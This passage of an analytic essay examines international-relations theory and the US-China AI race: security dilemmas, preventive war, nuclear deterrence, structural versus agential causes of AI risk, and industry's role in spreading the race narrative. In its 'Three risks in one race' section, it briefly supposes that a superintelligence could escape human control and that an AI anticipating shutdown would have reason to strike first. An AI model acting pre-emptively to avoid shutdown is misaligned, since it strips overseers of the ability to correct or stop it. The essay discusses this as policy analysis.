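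States may struggle to recognise when a rival is developing AI for defence. A model that finds security holes in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's, and the same data centre can serve hospitals or war planners. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore misjudge their relative strength and both enter a war expecting to win.

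Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would stand out more than military AI in general, because it would need the very largest data centres and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to manage with much less computing power. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that outsiders are unlikely to learn from external signs alone whether computers are doing civilian or military work, though checks built into hardware and software might help. Brundage's point seems stronger while companies keep building enormous data centres for ordinary customers, because satellite images of a data centre cannot show what its computers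 are training.

Whether AI will favour offence is much less clear. In another chapter of the same collection, James Fearon guesses that it would favour defence in conventional war, because better sensors and targeting do most harm to troops who have to cross open ground. Hacking by both sides might also make generals doubt that any complicated operation would work. But a state that could clear intruders out of its own networks while disabling its rival's networks would have a large advantage for a time, and AI-designed diseases might be easier to make than to stop.

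A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage. In 1914 Europe's leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A government that wrongly believed whoever built the first superintelligence would win everything might act just as rashly.

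A greater offensive advantage may not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence is strong, falls as offence gains the advantage, then partly recovers. Also, not every rivalry is a security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If Jervis was right, reassurance would not have been enough to end that rivalry, and it might not be enough between the United States and China.

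### When neither side can promise

Fearon's more basic complaint is that arguments from anarchy explain why states are able to fight but not why they do. War is expensive, so both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to roughly the result that fighting would produce. A good explanation of war has to show what prevents that deal.

"Rationalist Explanations for War" (Fearon, 1995) gives several reasons why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, where a deal would suit both sides today but one of them will gain by breaking it later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. Each now has a 50% chance of winning, but one is about to make a breakthrough in AI that will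 cut its rival's chance to 10%. The rival can expect to gain 40 on average by fighting now and nothing by fighting later, so it may attack now unless it can trust the other state to keep a deal after the breakthrough.

| | Before the breakthrough | After the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning | 50% | 10% |
| What it expects from war | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| What the rising state expects from war | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
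| Declining state's share in a deal that neither would fight to change | 40 to 60 | 0 to 20 |

A permanent equal split would give each state 50, more than the 40 each expects from fighting now. But after the breakthrough, the rising state can demand everything, and its rival will do no better by fighting. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks now, when it can expect 40, rather than wait and get nothing.

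The rising state might try to prevent war by conceding the whole prize until the breakthrough arrives. In Fearon's model, with these numbers, this works only if the period before the breakthrough accounts for at least 40% of the prize's total value. For a government that discounts the future by 5% a year, the next two years account for only about 10%. Preventive war is therefore more tempting when a decisive breakthrough seems close.

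In this example the two states understand each other perfectly. The declining state attacks even if it expects no invasion, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Better information about the rival's motives might help in a security dilemma, but it would not help here. However, the model assumes that the rising state always takes whatever it can get. The declining state would have less reason to attack if it had good reason to expect generosity, as Britain perhaps did from the United States. The model shows how anarchy affects two states with these motives, but it does not show that all states have them.

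The same logic can apply to anything that confers future power. Powell (2006) finds a single mechanism behind preventive war, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over such assets, and gives the example of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could become a similar asset in an AI race, since a concession there might alter every later negotiation.

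If each side lost 50 by fighting instead of 10, the declining state would gain nothing by attacking. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, so the example fits Europe before 1945 better than it fits the United States and China. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Leaders have since been more reluctant to start such wars. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, and in the early 1960s it considered striking China's nuclear sites but did not. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

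### The Manhattan Trap

Mearsheimer thought that the oceans and other great powers' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would keep any state from dominating the whole world, unless it had clear nuclear superiority. Superintelligence might create another exception. Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, to AI in a 2019 chapter on global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. On this theory, only global hegemony could end a state's insecurity, so a state that could achieve it would try to, and the others would have every reason to stop it. This is the bleakest version of the power-struggle account, though American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is some evidence against it.

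Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism instead, and accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. That would require progress too sudden for others to keep up with, and an AI that could overcome nuclear deterrence. They argue that China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and might consider a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish.

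They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win.
- It might keep the project secret, which would be very hard given the data centres, electricity and researchers involved.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to leave the project alone, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

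Good security does not solve the problem either. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

A state that won would face two more dangers. If its AI improved fast enough to overpower every army, there would be little time to work out how to control it. And if the state did control it, the few people in charge could carry out the kind of coup that worries Davidson and colleagues. For example, the leaders of an American project to defend democracy from Chinese AI could use their own AI to overthrow democracy in the United States.

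This is a strong reply to people who want to race for a decisive advantage, and it doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the chance of losing control. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, it doesn't apply to people who want AI for ordinary economic or military gains. It is also weaker against offensive realists, who would doubt that states want only to survive.

One of their examples shows how a government could still decide to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard losing control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, so they build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision.

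Different leaders would also change the outcome. If China had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI too, a president who thought human extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance would hold back even without an agreement. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Cold War slogans such as "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Realist theory doesn't predict which of these preferences a leader will have.

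### Three risks in one race

Rendall and colleagues accept much of this argument but are less sure that governments would respond so logically. In their October 2026 paper, they describe three ways a race could go wrong: a state could be overtaken, it could find itself at war, or humanity could lose control of AI. A state could be overtaken because at most one side can win, and the winner may not be the side that started the race.

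War could also begin without a deliberate strike on a data centre. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union took a step towards this with its "dead hand" system. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its command network.

Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and they may be unable to destroy a rival's programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious moment to attack. But the United States risked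 nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten a government at least as much. A race could also make an existing quarrel more dangerous, such as the one over Taiwan, which already worries both sides.

Theories of international relations usually leave out the third risk, that superintelligence could escape human control. If it did, it might take the top place in the hierarchy that Tinnirello describes. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and AI could face a security dilemma of their own before then. People might want to shut a system down before it became too powerful, and a system that anticipated this would have a reason to act first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

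### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Most of these dangers depend on a state gaining a decisive advantage, which Fearon doubts would happen. In the Perry World House collection, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but nobody can safely invade it because of its nuclear weapons. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state far behind in AI could still outbid one that cares less about the outcome.

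To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. A more intelligent planner would still lack the test data. Even if a defence stopped every missile, an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon argues more broadly that inventing a weapon is only the start, because people still have to build factories, train forces and settle arguments between organisations.

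He expects more danger from individuals and small groups that use AI to make biological weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust. He says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is more open to the idea of a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems and outwit its defences. Rendall and colleagues object that superintelligence is not unlikely to do much just because it is hard to imagine what it could do. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger.

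Fearon's argument is more convincing for AI that is only moderately ahead of people, since the obstacles he describes are physical and organisational, and a rival would have time to respond. Neither side has much evidence about AI that is vastly more intelligent than people. The objection about viruses shows only that a decisive advantage is possible, which is far from enough to justify racing. And if superintelligence could do everything Fearon rules out, it would be hard to be confident that any government could control it.

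If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to race or attack, but they may not believe him. Karl Mueller, also writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for war and peace than how close AGI really is. He adds that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them. States might also respond to a small threat to their deterrents by building more weapons and putting them on higher alert, which would create new risks.

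### States and developers compared

The power-struggle account resembles the structural case about developers, except that states compete for power instead of sales. A company can do well without leading its market. If the market grows from 100 to 1,000 while the company's share falls from 50% to 20%, its sales rise from 50 to 200. A state whose share of world power fell from 50% to 20% might also be richer, but it would have to worry about how stronger states would use their power. States therefore have more reason than companies to care about their relative position, at least with rivals they distrust.

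This account also depends much more on the decisive advantage than an explanation based on competition between companies does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a state should race: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it first would bring a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets it, and someone else is racing or will. Without the second assumption, no state wins the race for good, and those behind can catch up or join forces. Companies would still have reasons to hurry, because they can lose customers and investors every month even if nobody gains a decisive advantage.

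The kind of catastrophe also differs. In the models of competing developers, someone builds an unsafe system and it causes a disaster. A power struggle could kill millions of people before anyone had built superintelligence, or even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, because governments could go to war merely because they believed in it. It could also leave one government with safe, obedient AI and power that nobody could resist.

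Finally, companies are subject to governments, but no higher authority can regulate the United States or China. Congress could require every American developer to meet the same safety standard and fine those that didn't, which would remove much of the pressure to cut corners. This difference is the strongest reason to treat power struggles among states as a separate explanation, because they can also explain why domestic regulation fails. A government that fears a foreign rival may refuse to slow its own companies, and competition among those companies would then continue partly because of competition among states. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite foreign rivalry as a reason not to regulate.

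### Companies as independent powers

Rivalry between states can't explain how the AGI contest began. DeepMind and OpenAI both began mostly with private money and without a government programme to build AGI. By contrast, the US government paid for the Manhattan Project, owned its factories and decided what to do with the atomic bombs it produced.

Analysts often treat a state as a single decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, does this with the United States for simplicity. This is reasonable for studying how China would react to an American superintelligence, but it leaves out much of what happens inside the United States, where companies lobby the government, compete with each other and sell their models abroad. Some also publish models that a foreign rival can download.

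Waltz knew that he had left companies out of his theory. He argued in 1979 that states were still the most important actors, and that a different theory would be needed only if other organisations came to rival the great powers, which he saw no sign of. A frontier AI company has no army or territory, and a government can still raid its offices. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the enormous share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. American companies have more freedom, so how far a company counts as an independent power depends partly on the internal politics of its state, which belong to Waltz's second level.

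The structural case about developers has the opposite gap, because it tends to treat government as a possible regulator, although a government might also take over the leading company, order it to go faster or use its models for war. Neither account settles who would be in charge if a company in California built superintelligence first. The president would have legal authority and command of the armed forces, but the company's leaders would control the system and employ most of the people who understood it.

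## What it means to call one cause the main driver

Some of the disagreement between structural and agential explanations is about facts, such as how rivals would respond if one company slowed down. But some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because "the main cause" can mean several things. An invented example shows why. Suppose everyone accepts these chances of a catastrophe:

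| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful actors** | 1% | 5% |
| **Reckless actors** | 4% | 20% |

In a world with reckless actors and strong competition, the risk of catastrophe might be 20%. Replacing the reckless actors with careful ones would cut it to 5%, a reduction of 15 percentage points, while weakening competition instead would cut it to 4%, a reduction of 16 points. Someone who blames the actors can correctly cite the first figure, and someone who blames competition can correctly cite the second. But making both changes would cut the risk by only 19 points, to 1%. The separate reductions add up to 31 points because they both include the same 12 points, which either change would remove on its own.

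Starting from the best case gives much smaller numbers. Recklessness alone adds 3 points and competition alone adds 4. The other 12 points appear only when both are present.

### Causes that work together

Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, compares structure and agency to the battery and switch of a flashlight. The flashlight works only if it has a battery and the switch is on, so it would be silly to ask what percentage of the light comes from the switch.

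In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (1974) made a similar argument about genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. For the same reason, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

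Scientists often ask instead what accounts for differences within a population. Analysis of variance divides the variation in a trait, such as height, into parts associated with genes, with environment and with particular combinations of the two. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which genes and environments are common in that population, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed them.

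Suppose the four percentages describe the chance that a single company causes a serious accident, and a researcher compares twenty companies that all face equally strong competition. The careful ones have a 5% risk and the reckless ones 20%. Competition can't explain any of this difference because it is the same for all twenty, so the researcher will attribute all of it to management. But weaker competition would cut every company's risk by four-fifths. A researcher who instead compared reckless companies in crowded markets with reckless companies in sheltered ones would attribute all of the difference to competition.

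Anyone who compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is in much the same position as the first researcher. The three companies compete in one market, so comparing them can show that leadership matters but not how much competition matters. The effect of international anarchy is even harder to assess this way, because every modern state has existed under it.

Lewontin's medical example is inborn errors of metabolism, which doctors can sometimes treat even though the cause is genetic. A child with phenylketonuria differs from other children because of a gene, but a special diet prevents most of the brain damage. Similarly, a risk could come entirely from competition and still have an easy remedy that left competition alone, or it could come entirely from something else and have an easy remedy that changed competition. Northcott has since extended Lewontin's critique and argues that analysis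 of variance is poorly suited to measuring how strong a cause is.

Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add up. If the worst case in the example were 8% instead of 20%, recklessness would always add 3 percentage points and competition would always add 4, so each could be assigned its own share of the risk. In the actual example, the effects multiply. Recklessness makes the risk four times as high and competition makes it five times as high, whatever the state of the other. The two causes could be called independent in that sense, and weakening competition is therefore always slightly more effective here. But people want to reduce the chance of dying in a catastrophe, and the number of percentage points that careful actors remove falls from 15 to 3 once competition is weak.

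One can still divide the credit between structure and agency by averaging over the order in which they change. If competition weakens first, it removes 16 points and better actors then remove 3. If the actors improve first, they remove 15 and weaker competition then removes 4. The averages are 10 points for structure and 9 for agency, which add up to the total of 19. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group gains by cooperating. It is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but a government that can take only one measure needs to know what that measure would achieve from where the world is now, and the average doesn't show this.

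### Which alternatives are realistic

The example also assumes that someone could replace all the reckless actors with careful ones, or turn strong competition into weak competition. Real measures would probably do less. Suppose the best available treaty would weaken competition only enough to reduce the risk from 20% to 12%. The treaty would remove 8 points, while replacing all the reckless actors would remove 15 and so look almost twice as important. But if the likely successors to today's leaders come from the same small group of people and would reduce the risk only to 18%, replacing the leaders would remove just 2 points, and the treaty would be four times as important.

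Two people can agree on all four percentages and still disagree about the main cause, because one thinks treaties are hopeless and the other thinks boards never appoint anyone cautious. Each may well describe whatever they think nobody can change as background. According to Ross, people often overlook structures for this reason, since laws and economic systems usually change more slowly than individual decisions and seem harder to change.

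In a later comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke considered calling a risk an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if it is mostly due to malice, and structural if it is mostly due to incentives. He rejected the idea, partly because it is unclear what "mostly" means. The word does seem unclear unless the speaker also says what the cause is being compared with. For example, "competition is the main driver" is vague, but it becomes specific enough to be wrong if it means that a treaty would reduce the risk more than a change of leadership at the three largest companies.

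### The match and the drought

Structural and agential explanations can also answer different questions about the same event. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, the philosophers behind the boiling flask example, defended explanations that leave out detail. Their paper *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) discusses the common assumption that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the more closely it follows the mechanism that produced the event.

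In another essay from 1992, Jackson and Pettit distinguished the process that brings an event about from a condition that makes such an event likely whatever the details of the process. They called an explanation that cites the condition a program explanation. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) illustrates this with a forest fire after a long drought. Whatever lit the fire, the drought had left the forest so dry that many other things could have lit it. Jackson and Pettit write that such a condition ensures that there will be causes of the event, "if not the actual causes, then some others".

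Suppose a chief executive overrules the company's safety team and releases a model that goes on to cause a disaster. The decision explains why that model came out that week. If four rivals were a month behind with similar models and similar safety concerns, competition explains why some company was likely to release something like it that year. Both explanations can be true, because one is about an individual and the other is about the market. Robertson and Wilson point out that candidate explanations at different levels need not exclude each other, whereas those at the same level tend to, as a lightning strike and a discarded match do for a bushfire. Two accounts of which executive approved the release would compete in the same way.

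But a program explanation is a strong claim and can be false. If the four rivals were two years behind, or had already decided to wait, competition would not have ensured a release. Competition is also a weak explanation of the disaster itself in the invented example, because even with reckless actors and strong competition there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe. At most, competition ensures that someone takes the risk, and how often that risk ends in disaster depends largely on the technology.

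*Atomism versus holism in social ontology* objects that Jackson and Pettit say little about what social structures are and overlook the power of those structures to cause things. Its example is Southwest Airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights after a winter storm in December 2022. According to insiders and unions, the airline's scheduling software had been inadequate for years, but the company had put off an expensive upgrade while its executives answered for quarterly results. Unlike a drought, which only makes a forest dry, an organisation sets budgets, assigns crews and rewards managers. Market pressure alone doesn't explain the case, because other American airlines faced the same storm and the same pressure for quarterly profits, and most recovered much sooner.

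### Agents and structures that produce each other

Companies help to create the competition they face. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people can act only by using existing rules and resources, and that their use maintains or changes those rules and resources. Language is the usual example. English speakers have to follow a grammar they did not invent, but the grammar survives only because they use it, and it changes through their use.

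Wendt brought this idea into international relations in 1987. He thought neorealists were wrong to take states as given and world-system theorists were wrong to treat the system as if it existed apart from states. In his view each is part of what makes the other what it is, which is a stronger claim than saying they influence each other. Similarly, a company can be "behind" only if another is ahead, so the position that supposedly pushes it to hurry exists only because of what others have done. Some companies founded in response to this competition have also added to it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and in 2021 a group who wanted more emphasis on safety left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

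The view that structure and agency produce each other is true of nearly everything social, so it is little help in deciding where to intervene. A legislator who learns that companies and competition produce each other still has to decide whether to write a safety standard for the whole industry or give boards more power to dismiss a chief executive. The sociologist Margaret Archer criticised Giddens for merging structure and agency so closely that nobody could study how one affects the other. She proposed separating them by time. People inherit a structure, act within it, and in doing so preserve or change it.

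Claims about the main driver are easier to assess when they specify a time period. A company deciding this month whether to delay a release can't change how many rivals it has, but over ten years that number depends on what founders, investors and governments do.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

No evidence could show what percentage of the risk is structural, but evidence can help to answer three narrower questions:

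- Was the competition given, or did particular actors make it?
- Do actors under the same pressure behave alike?
- Would others step in if one actor stopped?

If the leaders caused the competition, or the competition determined who led, the whole increase in risk can be attributed to one cause. Suppose reckless leaders created the strong competition in the example by boasting that they would soon dominate everyone else. With careful leaders in their place, the risk would have been 1% instead of 20%, so all 19 points would be due to agency. Suppose instead that strong competition drove careful leaders out of business. Preventing it would have kept them in charge, so all 19 points would be due to structure. Lewontin described the same problem in genetics. If employers discriminate by skin colour, economic success could appear heritable in an analysis of variance, even though the discrimination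 causes the lower incomes.

Replacing the people who caused a risk doesn't always remove it. If rivals have already built their own laboratories in response to the leaders' boasting, replacing those leaders will lower the risk only to 5%. So a historian could be right to blame a few individuals for starting a race, and a government right to concentrate on rules for everyone.

A structural explanation predicts that actors under similar pressure will behave similarly. The political science site Good Authority suggests when to expect this. Leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine, and also in an emergency so plain that everyone would do the same, which the political scientist Robert Jervis compared to being in a room on fire. Between these extremes, leaders usually have several reasonable options and will often choose differently. Ross's account suggests looking at how many options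 an actor really has. One of her examples, which comes from Haslanger, is Jason, a factory worker who loses his job, however much he wants to work, because the city cancels the only bus that would get him there on time. An AI start-up that will run out of money unless it releases a model by the summer is almost as constrained, while Google is much less so because it earns enormous profits from advertising.

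Even if companies behave alike, they may do so because the job of leading them attracts and keeps people who accept the risks. It would be more informative to follow one company through a change of leader while its market stayed much the same, or to see what similar leaders do when the pressure on them changes. Such comparisons will never be conclusive because, as Good Authority says, nobody can rerun the same situation with a different leader.

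Replaceability is the degree to which another actor would do the same thing if a given actor stopped. It is easily confused with how alike actors are in their behavior. In the 1960s the political scientist Fred Greenstein, who studied personality in politics, distinguished the question of whether another person would have acted the same way from the question of whether the action affected the outcome. If only two companies can build a dangerous system and both would take the same safety shortcuts, they behave alike, but the risk may still fall a good deal if one stops. Companies can also differ greatly and still be replaceable. If a careful company closes and its researchers, chips and customers go to a reckless one, the risk may rise.

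The effect of one actor stopping AI development could differ between companies and states. Another American company might soon replace an American company that stopped, while no third country could quickly replace the United States or China. In that case, one chief executive's decision to stop would change little, but a decision by either government could change a great deal.

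## Whether the United States and China are in a race, and who made it one

American officials and company leaders often justify developing AI quickly by saying that otherwise China will get there first. If a few people invented this contest, that supports an agential explanation of the danger. If the two countries would have competed this way regardless of who governed them or ran their companies, that supports a structural or power-struggle explanation. The rivalry is real and older than the AI boom. There is much less evidence that both countries are racing to superintelligence, and American companies did a lot to spread that idea.

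### What would count as a race

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country races to AGI when the main purpose of its decisions about frontier AI is to get there first. It would avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow its rivals. A race also needs a finish line. Countries compete over economic growth, but this isn't a race because there is no point at which one of them wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the only plausible finish line in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, so the case for racing depends on whether AGI would provide one and whether a rival is racing or likely to race.

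It is doubtful that the race has a finish line, a point at which one country wins for good. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, holds that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. But he also observes that open models keep catching up with the frontier within months, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If followers catch up that quickly, the leader never wins outright. People who want to race reply that AI will soon automate AI research, after which a lead of a few months could become permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. This forecast could be right, but a government that doubts it has much less reason to race.

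The American government only partly fits the definition. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. But the government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as evidence that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems right, since a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware.

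Some of Donald Trump's advisers described a different contest, a struggle for market share that can go on indefinitely. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

The leading American companies fit the definition better. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks there are two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson 2026). The companies' race doesn't depend on China. OpenAI's founders had Google in mind when they started the company, and Google would still be a competitor if every Chinese laboratory closed.

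### How the story spread

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has done the most to trace where the race story came from. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026, he examines the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and the lasting dominance it would bring. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that a leader in AI could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he denies that China is racing to do so.

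His 2026 study with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, *When the Chips Are Down*, is about the part that technology companies played. One of the four summarised it in a companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article traces the history from 2017 to spring 2026 through testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers and officials' careers, and compares what people said about China with what they wanted from the government.

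In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, as Transformer recounts, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

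Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, many of whose members came from industry. In 2021 the commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Several of the officials behind the controls had worked at the same research centre or on the commission's staff. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general had turned into concern about China in particular.

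After ChatGPT came out that November, companies increasingly used the story of a race with China to argue against regulation at home. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules for training data. The published plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

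These episodes show that many people with something to gain told the story of a race, and the official's verdict on Altman suggests that at least one of them had little evidence for it. They are weaker evidence that the story changed what the government did. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he said he did so because it singled out the largest models regardless of their use. The companies also drew opposite conclusions from the story. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that democracies would stay ahead, while Nvidia said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's view and Trump's to Nvidia's. Lobbying may explain that difference, but talk of a race cannot, because officials under both presidents used it.

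Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also paid for some of the research centres behind the chip controls. The article discloses this and criticises those centres' influence, so the funding does not seem to have made it less critical.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. One theme was what Leach calls AI nationalism, and speakers dismissed other approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American. But midway through the series, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing scheme for advanced models. The testimony evidently didn't persuade them that the United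 States had to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead of China.

The lobbying itself has a partly structural explanation, because almost any company facing regulation would find a foreign rival useful. Zuckerberg used China against privacy rules years before AGI was a serious topic in Washington, and the AI Now Institute says in *US-China AI Race* that it was already warning about talk of an "AI arms race" in 2019. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry to earlier groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat, profited from competing with it, and exaggerated it. If Altman had never spoken to the intelligence officials, a defence contractor would probably have told them something similar.

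### Rivalry without the lobbyists

American policy toward China was hardening well before most politicians had heard of AGI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) dates the change to Barack Obama's "Pivot to Asia" in 2011. The 2017 National Security Strategy named China a strategic competitor, and the Biden administration kept that view, though it differed from Trump's on most things. The shift began four years before OpenAI existed, so lobbying by AI companies can't explain it.

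He and Heeks reviewed 62 publications on the supposed AI cold war and found serious arguments on both sides. Neorealists tend to see the rivalry as the inevitable result of a change in the balance of power. The best-known version is Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace the leading one. Critics reply that Allison chose his historical cases badly and that international institutions can make such a transition peaceful. Even if Allison is right, his theory predicts only that the two countries will compete, not that they will compete over superintelligence rather than ships, trade or Taiwan.

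The military side of the rivalry is easier to document. China's armed forces are moving toward what they call "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts describe AI as a focal point of competition between major powers. The Pentagon published a strategy in 2023 for adopting AI quickly enough to keep "decisive superiority on the battlefield". Each side therefore has good reason to watch the other's military AI. But targeting software and drone swarms do not require AGI, and two countries can compete over them for decades with no set endpoint that decides a winner.

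China also reacted to American technology before American politicians said much about a race. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best players of Go, a game that originated in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called this China's "Sputnik moment" and noted that the State Council published its plan less than two months after the last match. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already raised concerns about race rhetoric, but said that it "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announced ambition to lead the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work is consistent with this, because a country can want to lead the world in AI by 2030 without wanting to build superintelligence first.

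### China's stated aims

China's most detailed plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In its March 2026 five-year plan, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would need to do.

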